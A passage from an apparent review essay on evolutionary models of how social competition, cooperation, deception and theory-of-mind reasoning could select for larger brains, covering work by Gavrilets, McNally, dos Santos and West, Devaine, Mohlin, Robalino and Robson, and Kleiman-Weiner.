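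The two models seem to differ on whether companions make brains larger or smaller. In González-Forero and Gardner's, a partner's skill replaces some of a female's own, so she can manage with a smaller brain. In the cultural model, an animal benefits from what others know only after copying it into its own brain, so it needs room to store what it copies. Even in this model, brains shrink at first when animals begin to copy, because they no longer have to work everything out for themselves. They grow again once there is more to learn.

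In the cultural model, Machiavellian skills could also have contributed to brain growth. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* argues that any skill could drive the process if it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner reproduce. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that competition among our ancestors may first have improved their ability to understand other minds, which later helped them learn from one another. Their simulation can't test this because it keeps copying accuracy fixed. To find out whether understanding a teacher's intentions is worth the brain tissue it needs, they would have to let copying accuracy evolve and make more accurate copying require more brain tissue.

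## Models in which social games select for larger brains

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete only for food, and equally clever rivals gain nothing from their cleverness. A male competing for mates, by contrast, can father many young by outwitting his rivals, and he doesn't need what he wins to supply his brain with energy.

Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated this kind of competition in populations of 50 to 150 animals, about the size of a social group. Males compete using learned strategies, which could be anything that helps one male beat another, such as a deception or a way of making allies. They copy strategies from one another and occasionally invent or forget one. Genes control learning ability, which affects how fast a male picks up strategies, and cerebral capacity, which affects how many he can hold.

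When two males meet, the one whose strategies have the higher total value will probably win, and males who win more contests have more mates. In the standard runs, a male who wins half his contests has one mate and a male who wins them all has ten. Under these settings, even a small advantage greatly increases mating success. A male who knows one more strategy of average value than his rivals wins about 56% of his contests and has about 1.5 mates.

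Learning ability and capacity both make an animal more likely to die before adulthood. Females inherit these traits too and run the same risk, although only males use the strategies. An animal with the highest possible values of both traits is 22% less likely to survive than one with neither.

### Two changes that are harmful alone

The simulated animals start with no learning ability and no capacity to store strategies, and for thousands of generations almost nothing changes. During this dormant phase, males invent strategies but nobody else learns them. A male needs learning ability to acquire a strategy and capacity to store it, so having only one of these traits just raises his risk of dying young. The dormant phase ends when a gene for one trait happens to stay in the population long enough for a gene for the other to arise, and the males with both live long enough to learn something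 useful.

The harm is tiny at first. With 16 genes for each trait, a single mutant copy of one gene raises the risk of dying young by about 1 in 8,000, which is too little for selection to reliably remove the mutation from a population of 100. The wait is mostly for the right mutations to appear, so it is shorter in larger populations and when more genes affect each trait. It could be much longer if the first steps towards a larger brain were more dangerous.

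With settings that Gavrilets and Vose consider realistic, the dormant phase lasts roughly 5,000 to 25,000 generations. In the explosive phase that follows, each increase in either trait lets males learn more strategies and win more mates, and both traits reach high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. The paper gives an overall time scale of 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years at 25 years per generation. The fossil record looks less like a single burst, since Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew within one human species after another.

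Brains in the model grow to hold more strategies, but the average complexity of those strategies falls. Complex strategies are usually more useful in a contest, but simple ones spread faster because they are easier to copy. Males never have to predict what a rival will do, so the model is as much about storing knowledge as about outwitting others. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses it as an example of how culture could enlarge brains through Machiavellian skills.

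### Where the growth stops

In the saturation phase, the risk of dying young stops further growth. Where growth stops depends partly on how many mates a successful male gets. The table gives averages from runs in which learning ability could reach 1 and capacity 64.

| Mates of a male who wins every contest | Learning ability | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 57.0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 47.5 |

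Cutting the winner's number of mates to a quarter lowers capacity by only 17%. Gavrilets and Vose suggest that cognitive abilities may decline in modern societies, where social success brings fewer extra children. But they did not test winners with fewer than five mates, and they say the model should not be applied directly to human history.

Capacity also ends up close to the highest value the model allows. The risk depends on capacity as a share of that maximum, so raising the maximum lowers the risk at any given capacity. A capacity of 32 lowers survival by 12% if the maximum is 32, but by only 3% if it is 64. We can therefore use this model to show that social competition could make brains larger, but not to estimate how large.

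The growth in brain size does not benefit the population. Every female gives birth at the same rate, so contests decide only which males are the fathers. In the runs where a winner has ten mates, the average animal ends up about 10% less likely to reach adulthood than its small-brained ancestors. This is Humphrey's ratchet, and brains stay large because a male with a smaller brain would lose his mates to larger-brained males.

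In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, intense competition to breed worked against learning from others. Gavrilets and Vose's model avoids that problem by assuming that males copy others once they are able to. It also leaves out harmful strategies, which would delay the explosion, and any preference for copying successful males, which would probably speed it up.

### Neural networks that play repeated games

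In real groups, animals also cooperate, and a clever animal may benefit from choosing when to do so. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, let simple neural networks evolve while playing one of two games. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect, and they earn these points:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
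| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | 1 for the cooperator, 7 for the defector | 2 for the cooperator, 8 for the defector |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. If players meet only once, cooperation should disappear in the prisoner's dilemma and, according to McNally and colleagues, settle at 23% of moves in the snowdrift game.

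A network receives its own and its partner's points from the previous round and produces a probability of cooperating. It can have up to ten nodes that do calculations between input and output, and up to ten that store a calculating node's last state, which gives it a memory of earlier rounds. The number of these nodes is the measure of intelligence, and a network with none repeats its first move forever.

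Each of the 50 networks in a population plays a repeated game with every other. Its fitness is its average points per round minus 0.01 for each node, so even the largest network loses only 0.2 points. Networks with higher fitness have more offspring, and mutations change the connections or add and remove nodes. McNally and colleagues ran the simulation ten times for each game, for 50,000 generations each time. In every generation they measured selection for intelligence as the covariance between fitness and number of nodes, which is positive when larger networks tend to have higher fitness.

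### Why selection for intelligence comes and goes

The networks evolved behaviour close to well-known strategies. Some resembled tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, though many of these retaliated only after two or more defections. Others resembled Pavlov, which repeats a move that scored well and otherwise switches. Some were false cooperators, which cooperate at first and then defect.

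Selection for intelligence was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single-round game. When nearly everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, an intelligent network has nobody to cooperate with, so its nodes bring no benefit. Once some partners cooperate, it benefits from telling them apart from defectors. Strategies that cooperate only a little drive selection for intelligence at first, and more cooperative ones take over as cooperation spreads. When at least half of all moves were cooperative, selection for intelligence rose with the share of tit-for-tat-like networks (a correlation of 0.55) and Pavlov-like ones (0.32). At lower levels of cooperation, both correlations were slightly negative.

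McNally and colleagues call this a Machiavellian arms race, because complex strategies select for complex strategies that can outwit them. But the arms race tends not to last. Among tit-for-tat players, a network that always cooperates gets the same 6 points a round as they do, without needing any nodes. It also makes fewer mistakes, since networks that respond to their partners behave more erratically. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread, and then a defector can get 7 points a round from each of them. Cooperation falls, and the cycle can start again.

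A network benefits from judging its partners only while those partners differ from one another. Selection for larger networks therefore comes in bursts, even though the penalty for each node stays constant. The model omits much of what Dunbar thinks is hard about social life, because a network plays one partner at a time and never has to keep track of how its partners treat each other.

### Does intelligence reduce cooperation?

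Populations with more nodes cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of −0.23) and very slightly more in the snowdrift game (0.0089). In both games, cooperation varied more widely when intelligence was higher.

In *Intelligence as a bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, PhilGoetz (2012) objected that the snowdrift result relies on a rank correlation. Rank correlations use only the order of the data points, so many tiny increases can outweigh a few large falls. PhilGoetz read the paper's graph as showing that intelligence lowered average cooperation in both games, and suggested that intelligence is like pollution, which benefits one party at everyone else's expense.

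The statistical complaint is fair, since a correlation of 0.0089 accounts for less than 0.01% of the variation in ranks. The correlation is statistically significant only because the simulations produced half a million generations per game. Average cooperation in the snowdrift game shows little trend.

The comparison with pollution is much weaker. In the snowdrift game, less cooperation doesn't always mean fewer points, because a cooperator and a defector earn 10 between them, the same as two cooperators. The total falls only when both defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation doesn't show that intelligence caused cooperation to fall, since networks grow while cooperation rises and may still be large when it collapses. As a commenter on the post pointed out, the games also contain nothing like an invention, which benefits people other than the inventor.

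### Deceiving conditional cooperators

False cooperators benefit from others' cooperation by seeming willing to return it. McNally and Jackson, who compared deception across primates, also built a simple mathematical model of this with three kinds of player. Conditional cooperators cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate. Honest defectors never cooperate and don't hide it. Tactical deceivers never cooperate either, but try to hide it.

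A player that cooperates loses c, and its partner gains b. Conditional cooperators mistakenly cooperate with a share s of honest defectors. Deception works in a share q of the meetings where a conditional cooperator would otherwise have detected the defector, so deceivers receive cooperation in a share q + s − qs of their meetings with conditional cooperators. The effort of deceiving lowers a deceiver's payoff by d.

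McNally and Jackson use b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2 in their examples. With these values, conditional cooperators earn 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 from each other. If deception works 80% of the time, a rare deceiver among them receives cooperation in 84% of its meetings and earns 1.26 − d. As long as d is below 0.26, deceivers earn more than cooperators and take over. Once everyone is a deceiver, nobody is left to deceive and each earns −d, so honest defectors, who earn 0, replace them. If deception works only half the time, a rare deceiver earns 0.9 − d, which is less than the cooperators earn, so deception can't spread.

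Deceivers can persist if deception gets harder as it becomes common, for instance because cooperators learn to spot it. McNally and Jackson let deception's success rate q equal the share of players who are not deceivers. With d set at 0.2, the population settles at about 68% conditional cooperators and 32% deceivers, and honest defectors can't invade. Everyone earns about 0.56, a little over half of what cooperators earned before deceivers arrived.

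This model does not include brains. It subtracts d from a deceiver's payoff to represent whatever deception requires, while cooperators get better at detecting deception without losing any payoff. The model gives a reason for deception to evolve among cooperators, but whether this requires a larger brain depends on what deception and detection involve.

### Cleverness among relatives

McNally and colleagues suggest that high relatedness could hinder the evolution of intelligence, because close relatives can cooperate unconditionally and have no need to judge one another. Dos Santos and West (2018), in *The coevolution of cooperation and cognition in humans*, argue that relatedness could instead have started the process. They propose that our ancestors first cooperated in small groups of kin, that intelligence then made cooperation more productive, and that cooperation could continue after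 groups grew larger and were made up mostly of strangers. *Collaboration leads to cooperation on sparse networks* describes their model as a formal version of the idea that humans' cooperative nature allowed advanced thinking to evolve.

In the model, an animal can contribute to a shared product at a cost c. Each contribution is worth b, which the n group members share equally. An animal can also take on a cost d to develop better cognition, which adds to the value of its contributions.

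Suppose that n is 15, b is 1, c is 0.1 and d is 0.05. Each contributor gets back 1/15, or about 0.07, from its own contribution, which is less than the 0.1 it gave up. Strangers won't contribute, but animals will if the average relatedness in the group is above about 0.04, slightly higher than between second cousins. If cognition adds 2.5 to the value of a contribution, a clever contributor gets back 3.5/15, or about 0.23, so contributing benefits it even among strangers. If it gave up its cleverness, it would lose 0.17 and save only 0.05. Dos Santos and West ran simulations in which relatedness dropped to 0.01 halfway through, and cooperation continued after the drop if cognition was productive enough.

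Dos Santos and West use 2.5, a generous figure, in their main illustration. It makes a clever animal's contribution three and a half times as valuable, while the animal loses half as much fitness by contributing. Nobody has measured anything comparable in early humans. Dos Santos and West suggest testing a related assumption, that clever cooperators achieve more together than the sum of what each adds. If they do, ten specialised hunters should succeed more than twice as often as five. This extra benefit can help to keep cognition in a population, but in the model it can't start the evolution of cognition, because a lone clever animal has nobody to coordinate with.

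They also tried a Machiavellian version, in which cleverer animals take more than their fair share. Cognition then evolves even among strangers, provided some of them cooperate. Suppose cleverness doesn't increase what the group produces, and a fully clever animal's claim on the product is twice that of an animal with no cleverness. With the same group size and costs, about 5% cooperation is enough for cleverness to spread. Once every animal is clever, they all get equal shares again, and each bears the 0.05 cost of cleverness without gaining anything. But an animal that gave up its cleverness would get only about half a share.

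Relatedness works against this kind of cleverness, because an animal that cheats its kin harms others that carry its genes. This helps to reconcile the two papers, since kinship favours cleverness that enlarges the shared product rather than only redistributing it.

### Fighting other groups

Groups of animals can also compete with each other. Gavrilets (2015), in *Collective action and the collaborative brain*, modelled an ability to collaborate that carries a fitness penalty but makes a group stronger than the sum of its members' efforts. He compared groups that contend with nature, for example by hunting or driving off predators, with groups that fight each other over territory and other resources.

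The ability to combine efforts seldom evolved when groups struggled against nature. If members make little effort at first, combining it better achieves almost nothing, so the ability only reduces their fitness. It evolved much more easily in conflict between groups, where success depends on being stronger than the neighbours and a losing group may be wiped out. Gavrilets concludes that collaboration probably evolved first in fighting and that animals then used it for hunting.

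How much of the ability evolves still depends on how much fitness an animal gives up for it. Let s be the share of fitness given up for each unit of the ability. In Gavrilets's approximation, the ability evolves in conflicts only if s is below ln(n)/(n − 1), where n is the group size. This limit is about 0.30 for a group of eight. If s is 0.2, a group of eight evolves an ability of about 1.6. Eight animals that each put in one unit of effort then have a combined strength of about 30 instead of 8. At the same s, groups of twelve evolve an ability of only about 0.6.

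Larger groups therefore make abilities that carry a fitness penalty harder to evolve here, as they do in dos Santos and West's main model. These results seem to contradict the social brain hypothesis, in which larger groups select for larger brains, because the models concern shared products, where each animal's own contribution matters less as the group grows. Dunbar's argument is about keeping track of relationships, which the animals in these models don't have to do.

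### Which assumptions decide the outcome

| Model | What cleverness brings | What it costs | Can simpler animals return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gavrilets and Vose | Mates, at rivals' expense | Risk of dying young, tiny for small brains | Not while winners get many mates |
| McNally and colleagues | Better choice of when to cooperate | 0.01 points per node | Yes, when most partners cooperate |
| McNally and Jackson | Cooperation without returning it | A fixed cost for deceivers | Yes, unless deception gets harder as it spreads |
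| Dos Santos and West | A larger product or a larger share | A fixed cost during development | Not once cognition is productive enough |
| Gavrilets | Victory over other groups | A share of fitness per unit of ability | Yes, if the ability is too costly |

Selection can favour simpler animals again when cleverness solves a problem so well that the problem disappears. A network that can detect defectors is useful only while there are defectors, and after that it is a burden. Competition for mates never ends like this, because males always have rivals. Rivalry is therefore a more dependable source of selection for large brains than detecting defectors, but also a more wasteful one.

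But rivalry over food doesn't have the same effect in the energy-based human model, so what the winner gets matters as much as the contest. A male who wins more mates can have several times as many offspring, while extra food has to supply the energy for the brain that won it. Gavrilets and Vose's model also suits some species better than others, because it assumes that learned strategies decide males' contests for mates. In many species with intense competition among males, such as elephant seals, size and strength decide most contests.

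In all five models, an animal's ability carries a penalty whether or not the animal uses it on a given day, which fits what physiologists have found about brain tissue. But the modellers chose the size of the penalty rather than measuring it. McNally and colleagues could have subtracted 0.1 points per node instead of 0.01, and the largest networks would then have lost 2 of the 6 points that mutual cooperation earns. We can conclude from these models that social games could have selected for larger brains, but not that the benefits outweighed the energy a real ape's brain uses.

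Most of these animals also don't model their partners in any detail. The neural networks come closest, since some use a partner's past behaviour to decide how to treat it, but they lose fitness for each node, not for each prediction. Penalising the prediction itself requires a different kind of model, in which players choose how deeply to reason.

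## Models of when and how deeply to reason about others

Suppose that strangers meet in pairs, each pair only once, and that each can help the other. Helping costs the helper c = 1 and gives the partner b = 3. The numbers are only an illustration, but they show when it is worth finding out what a partner will do. The population contains three types:

- Unconditional cooperators help everyone.
- Defectors help nobody.
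- Inspectors pay k = 0.1 to read each partner perfectly, then help anyone who is not a defector.

The table gives what each type earns from one meeting.

| | With a cooperator | With an inspector | With a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Inspector | 1.9 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Defector | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Let d be the share of defectors. A cooperator earns 2 − 3d on average, and an inspector earns 1.9 − 2d. An inspector loses k at every meeting but avoids losing c only when it meets a defector, so it does better than a cooperator only if d is above k/c, which is 0.1 here.

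All three types get the same payoff, 1.70, when the population has 10% defectors, 33% inspectors and 57% unconditional cooperators. If inspecting takes 0.2 off an inspector's payoff instead of 0.1, the share of defectors doubles to 20% and everyone's payoff falls to 1.40. The share of inspectors stays at 33% because it equals c/b, which does not depend on that deduction.

This mixture does not last under replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If defectors fall slightly below 10%, inspectors earn less than unconditional cooperators and become rarer, which leaves defectors more partners to exploit. Defectors then spread past 10% before inspectors recover. Close to the balance point, each cycle is about 2.4 times as wide as the one before. Eventually defectors take over almost completely, and the few remaining inspectors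 rarely meet anyone worth helping.

A population of defectors, by contrast, is stable, because each defector earns 0, while a lone inspector earns −0.1 and a lone cooperator earns −1. In a population of only inspectors and defectors, inspectors must make up more than 5% to do better than defectors. The neural networks that McNally and colleagues evolved went through similar cycles, but they played repeated games, in which cooperation could recover.

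### Choosing when to look

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) had considered the related problem of whether a selfish person would want a conscience. A blush can give away a lie, but being known to blush helps where people need to trust one another. In Frank's model, telling honest people from dishonest ones takes effort, and honest people make the effort only when dishonest ones are common enough. The population settles at a stable mixture of the two.

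The share of defectors settles because cooperators can change their behaviour immediately. Suppose every cooperator in our example could decide each day whether to inspect. Once defectors passed 10%, all the cooperators would inspect, and defectors would earn nothing and decline. Below 10%, nobody would inspect and defectors would spread again, so their share would stay near 10%. In the unstable version, inspecting is an inherited trait, so its frequency takes generations to change.

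Frank's version suits resources such as time and attention, which people save when they choose not to look. The inherited version better fits brain tissue, which uses energy constantly. Among trustworthy neighbours, apes with less brain tissue would gradually replace those with more.

Inspectors could also prevent this decline by refusing to help unconditional cooperators. In the example, inspectors who help only other inspectors earn 1.9 from each other. A defector among them earns 0 and an unconditional cooperator earns −1, so neither can spread. These inspectors would still have to exceed 5% of the population to establish themselves among defectors.

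Han, Pereira and Santos, in *Corpus-based Intention Recognition in Cooperation Dilemmas*, simulated a player that behaves rather like this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It has a record of how several known strategies play in each situation. It works out which of them would most probably have produced its partner's moves, then chooses its own moves accordingly, exploiting unconditional cooperators and protecting itself against unconditional defectors. It also beat well-known strategies such as tit-for-tat, even when players sometimes made mistakes and recognising intentions slightly reduced its payoff.

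The task is easier than the one an animal faces, because each simulated partner uses one of a few strategies, none of which involves inferring the recogniser's intentions in return.

### Five depths and two games

Reasoning about a partner gets harder when the partner is reasoning too. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated players whose depth of reasoning ranged from level 0 to level 4. Members of the same team later used this kind of model to study how primates guess which hand holds a piece of fruit.

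As in that study, level-0 players only track their opponent's past choices, and level-1 players assume that their opponent is doing this. Players at level 2 and above must also infer their opponent's level, which they always assume is lower than their own. Every pair of levels played two games for up to 512 rounds, and the team repeated each simulation 500 times.

In hide-and-seek, one player wins if both choose the same place, and the other wins if they don't. Deeper reasoners beat shallower ones. For example, level 1 reasoners predicted level 0 reasoners very well, while level 0 reasoners were almost always wrong about them.

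Deeper reasoners won by less as the gap between levels grew, because they had more to infer. A level-4 player has to work out from the same sequence of choices both which of four kinds of opponent it faces and what that opponent believes. Devaine and colleagues call this an informational cost. It was too small to keep the shallower reasoners from dying out under replicator dynamics. Level 0 disappeared first, followed by levels 1, 2 and 3, leaving only level 4.

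The simulation included no level above 4, so hide-and-seek does not show where depth would stop increasing. Because one player's win is always the other's loss, a population of level-4 players scores zero on average, the same as a population of level-0 players. Two players of the same level predicted each other no better than chance. If each extra level needed more brain tissue, this escalation would be Humphrey's ratchet.

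In the other game, battle of the sexes, the players prefer different options but both do best when they choose the same one. Here a less sophisticated player did not suffer from having a deeper partner. Level-1 players paired with deeper ones did best of all. Two level-0 players failed to coordinate, and so did two level-1 players. Depth beyond level 2 brought no further gain.

Two level-2 players coordinate well because one mistakenly comes to believe that its partner is level 0, while the other mistakenly believes that its partner is level 1. They therefore behave like a pair with unequal depths of reasoning, and such pairs coordinate easily. When battle of the sexes was the only game, level 0 disappeared quickly and the population settled at a mixture of levels 1 and 2.

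Most animals compete in some encounters and cooperate in others, so the team varied the proportions of the two games. The deepest reasoners dominated until battle of the sexes became common enough, after which populations consisted mainly of levels 1 and 2. When each game lasted longer, a smaller share of battle of the sexes was enough to cause this change. Level 0 survived only when partners met for a single round.

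Natural selection can therefore limit depth of reasoning even if deeper reasoning needs no extra brain tissue. But where competition dominates, nothing in the model stops depth from increasing, so a limit would have to come from something else, such as the energy the brain uses. Where coordination is common, a loss of fitness for each added level could also reduce the number of level-2 players, because their benefit from the extra step would have to exceed that loss.

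The mixture of levels 1 and 2 roughly matches experiments with people. Devaine and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of people are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2, with fewer at each higher level. Their model does not explain the 20% at level 0, because level 0 dies out in almost every simulation. They point out that the experiments measure how people choose in unfamiliar games, whereas their levels describe how players learn about an opponent.

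The model also does not explain why anyone helps others when doing so leaves them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, players of every level defect. Better prediction does not give a selfish player a reason to cooperate in this game.

### When a shallower player is right

Deeper reasoning often leads to the same action as shallower reasoning. In *Evolution of theories of mind*, Mohlin (2012) studied a model in which level-0 players choose at random and players at each higher level choose the best reply to the level just below. He found that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

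A contest over food shows how this can happen. If both animals yield, they share the food and get 2 each. If one grabs and the other yields, the grabber gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both grab, they fight and get nothing.

- Level 1 expects a random partner. Grabbing would earn 2 on average and yielding 1.5, so it grabs.
- Level 2 expects a grabber, so it yields and gets 1 instead of nothing.
- Level 3 expects an animal that yields, so it grabs.

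Levels 1 and 2 get the same payoff when a third of the population yields, and the two can coexist. Level 3 always acts like level 1, so its two extra steps of reasoning don't increase its payoff. If each step reduced the payoff even slightly, level 3 would do worse than level 1.

*Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conclusion from Dale Stahl's 1993 model, that being right is as good as being smart. Mohlin also extended his result to populations containing a type that plays a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

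### Paying to deceive

Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, modelled individuals who each have preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, with higher levels subtracting more from fitness. When two individuals of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one sees the other's preferences and can make its opponent believe anything about what it intends to do. Individuals of the same level see each other's preferences.

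In earlier models, including models of the kind Frank pioneered, others can see a person's preferences. This is a weakness because, if people trust those who blush, selection should favour liars who blush at the right moments. To fix this, Heller and Mohlin let the ability to deceive evolve along with the preferences.

They found that in most games, a population can be stable only if everyone plays the action that is best for a pair when both choose it. If the cleverest members of a population played a worse action, an equally clever mutant could copy their behaviour towards everyone else but play the better action with its own kind. It would earn more than they do and spread.

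How much cleverness persists depends on the game. If the best joint action is also each player's best reply to itself, a population can be stable with everyone at the lowest cognitive level, because nobody benefits from deceiving a partner who is already doing what suits them both. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best for the pair, but each player does better by defecting, and the model has no stable population.

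Different levels of reasoning can coexist in a contest such as rock-paper-scissors, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose the player at the higher level always wins 1 point from the other, players at the same level break even on average, and each level above level 1 lowers a player's score by 0.7. With 30% of players at level 1, 40% at level 2 and 30% at level 3, players at every level average −0.7. A player who moved up to level 4 would win every contest but average 1 − 2.1 = −1.1.

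If each level of reasoning lowers a player's payoff by only 0.3, seven levels can coexist, and everyone ends up with −0.9, compared with 0 if they all stayed at level 1. In this kind of contest, making each level less costly leaves everyone worse off because players reason so much more deeply.

Heller and Mohlin's main result depends on what equally clever players know about each other's preferences. If they cannot see them, a population can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. The assumption that the cleverer player can always deceive the other is also extreme, though Heller and Mohlin chose it deliberately to make their main result harder to obtain. In the published version, deception works in only some meetings.

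### Mistakes that help

Reasoning too far can also lose players a benefit they could have shared. Lenaerts and colleagues studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or let it continue. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles at every step. Whoever ends the game takes 80% of the pot, and the other player gets 20%. If neither has ended it after four steps, the pot doubles once more and the first player gets 80%.

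At the fourth step, the second player can take 3.2, or let the game continue and get 1.6. A first player who expects the second to take the 3.2 should end the game at the third step, and the same argument applies at the second step and then the first. Perfect reasoners therefore end the game at once, with 0.4 for the first player and 0.1 for the second. In experiments, most people stop between a third and two thirds of the way through.

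Lenaerts and colleagues simulated 500 individuals, each with a depth of reasoning from 0 to 4 and an expectation about when people stop. Each individual assumes that the others share its expectation but reason one level less deeply. At each level of reasoning, it may make a mistake and arrive one step too early or too late.

At an error rate of about 19%, which fitted the human data best, level 2 was the most common depth of reasoning and level 4 the rarest, although deeper reasoning was not penalised. The players also came to start from the optimistic belief that others would stop late, but usually stopped earlier than that themselves.

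Players who stop late can do well because the pot grows. Two players who both stop at the first opportunity earn 0.25 each on average over the two roles, but they average 1.0 if the game ends at the third step. Players using one common strategy began by expecting that nobody would ever stop, then reasoned three levels deep, with mistakes. When the error rate was below about 6%, this strategy lost to players who stopped immediately. Above about 12%, it was the more likely of the two to take over.

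The match with experiments is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lenaerts and colleagues chose the error rate and the strength of selection to fit the human results. They also tried three ways of reasoning, and only one made level 2 common, while the other two favoured levels 0 and 1. When the pot stayed the same size instead of growing, most players stopped early and reasoned little or not at all, so the prospect of a larger reward later is part of the explanation, along with the errors.

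### Why one familiar game needs only a rule

In most of these models, players face only one or two games. In a familiar game, an animal can learn or inherit a good rule without any idea of what its partner wants. A tit-for-tat player, for example, only has to remember its partner's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating and defecting mean the same thing in every round.

A rule that prescribes specific moves fails when the payoffs change. In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, Qi and Vul compared tit-for-tat with players who look at the payoffs of each new game. Some of these players assumed that their partner chose at random. Others modelled the partner, estimating from its choices how much it wanted to help or hurt them. Each group included selfish, generous and spiteful players, and every pair played 100 rounds.

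Qi and Vul made the games more varied in three steps:

- The payoffs changed, but every game was still a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat came to dominate the population.
- The games could be of any kind in which both players faced the same choices and payoffs. Tit-for-tat quickly declined, and the population settled at about 70% selfish players who did not model their partners and 30% selfish players who did.
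- The two players' payoffs could also differ from each other. Tit-for-tat did no better than choosing at random, and selfish players who modelled their partners took over.

In the middle step, players who looked at the payoffs without modelling anyone did better than players who modelled their partners. Varied payoffs are therefore enough to defeat a rule like tit-for-tat, but modelling a partner is only worthwhile when payoffs vary more. Qi and Vul started every evolutionary simulation with equal numbers of each type and did not penalise modelling, so they may have overstated how easily modelling spreads.

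Penalties for complexity can also favour a general ability over many separate rules. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* compares players who always take a fixed action with players who calculate the best reply. In a single game, the fixed action wins because it is simpler. Across several games, a player with fixed actions needs a separate one for each game, and calculating becomes stable if the penalty per fixed action is large enough. For example, if the penalty is 1 for the ability to calculate and 0.05 for each fixed action, calculating has the smaller total penalty once an animal faces more than 20 games.

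### Learning what others want

New games can favour modelling even if players can learn each old game perfectly. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) proves this for games in which players move in turn and can see all earlier moves. In the simplest version, one player chooses left or right, and another then chooses between the two outcomes on that side. Each player knows their own preferences but not the other's. From time to time, a new outcome appears.

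Naive players learn each game separately. Sophisticated players watch what their opponents choose, learn which outcomes they prefer, and can use this knowledge in games they have never seen. This helps because each new outcome adds far more new games than new preferences to learn.

Suppose the hundredth outcome has just appeared. A sophisticated player has to find out how opponents rank it against the other 99, while a naive player faces about 3.9 million new games, since each game combines four outcomes. If 10,000 rounds pass before the next outcome arrives, the sophisticated player can expect to see most of the 99 comparisons, but the naive player can see at most 10,000 of the new games.

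Robalino and Robson proved that sophisticated players who also choose the best reply take over in the long run if new outcomes appear at an intermediate rate. In the two-player example, with N outcomes available, the number of rounds before the next one appears must grow faster than N but more slowly than N³. If new outcomes appear too quickly, nobody can keep up, and if they appear too slowly, naive players have already seen most of the games.

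The result holds even if sophistication slightly lowers a player's payoff in every game. With little novelty, though, even a small reduction might favour naive players. Robalino and Robson add that naive players may need more memory, since they have to remember games and not just preferences. That is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much brain tissue either kind of memory needs.

The model fits the social brain hypothesis imperfectly. Everyone who moves at the same stage has the same preferences, so a sophisticated player learns about a whole class of opponents and doesn't need to tell individuals apart. Partners also change at random in a large population, so nobody gains by hiding what they want. Robalino and Robson acknowledge that a player who was the only one in its role might well choose a worse outcome to mislead an opponent. Baboons that live together for years are closer to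 this case.

Qi and Vul object that these players memorise preferences between particular outcomes rather than understand their opponents. When a new outcome appears, they have to learn where it ranks from scratch. A player who had noticed that an opponent was generous could make a reasonable guess immediately.

People do seem to learn one another's preferences. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of “Theory of Mind”*, had pairs of volunteers play 90 games, each built by drawing outcomes from a fixed set. Volunteers who moved first got significantly better at predicting the second player's preferences but showed no significant learning of particular games. Those who reported fewer autism-related traits on a questionnaire tended to learn the preferences faster. The experiment shows that people have this ability, but it can't show that the ability evolved because of novelty.

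### Recognising a similar partner

Players in these models predict others but, apart from some of Qi and Vul's types, have no reason to care what happens to them. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, a player that uses prediction to decide whom to care about. It values its partner's payoff as well as its own, but multiplies the partner's payoff by its estimate of the probability that the partner is also a Reciprocator.

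Suppose Bob, a Reciprocator, can pay 1 to give Alice 3. If he thinks the probability that Alice is also a Reciprocator is p, giving is worth 3p − 1 to him, so he gives if p is above one third. He starts with p at 0.5, and assigns a probability of 0.25 to Alice being selfish and 0.25 to her being altruistic towards everyone.

If Alice gives first, p rises to about two thirds and Bob gives too. If she keeps her money instead, p falls below 5%, even allowing for a 2.5% chance of an accident, and Bob stops giving.

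If Bob has already refused to give to Alice, her own refusal to give may mean that she is selfish, or that she is a Reciprocator who now thinks Bob is selfish. To judge her fairly, Bob has to consider what she believes about him. Otherwise he would mistake justified retaliation for selfishness, and two Reciprocators could stop cooperating because of one accident.

Reasoning about each other's beliefs normally leads to an endless chain of "I think that you think that I think". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid it by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob assumes Alice believes about him what an outsider would believe after seeing those shared events, so he can reason about her beliefs without choosing a depth. This is a serious alternative to level models, in which each extra step requires another model inside the last.

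The team tested the Reciprocator in games that never repeated exactly. The number of people affected, the options, the costs and the benefits all varied, and no option had a label such as "cooperate". In populations of ten, Reciprocators became the most common type when pairs played at least three rounds. In nine-round games, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of moves were accidental.

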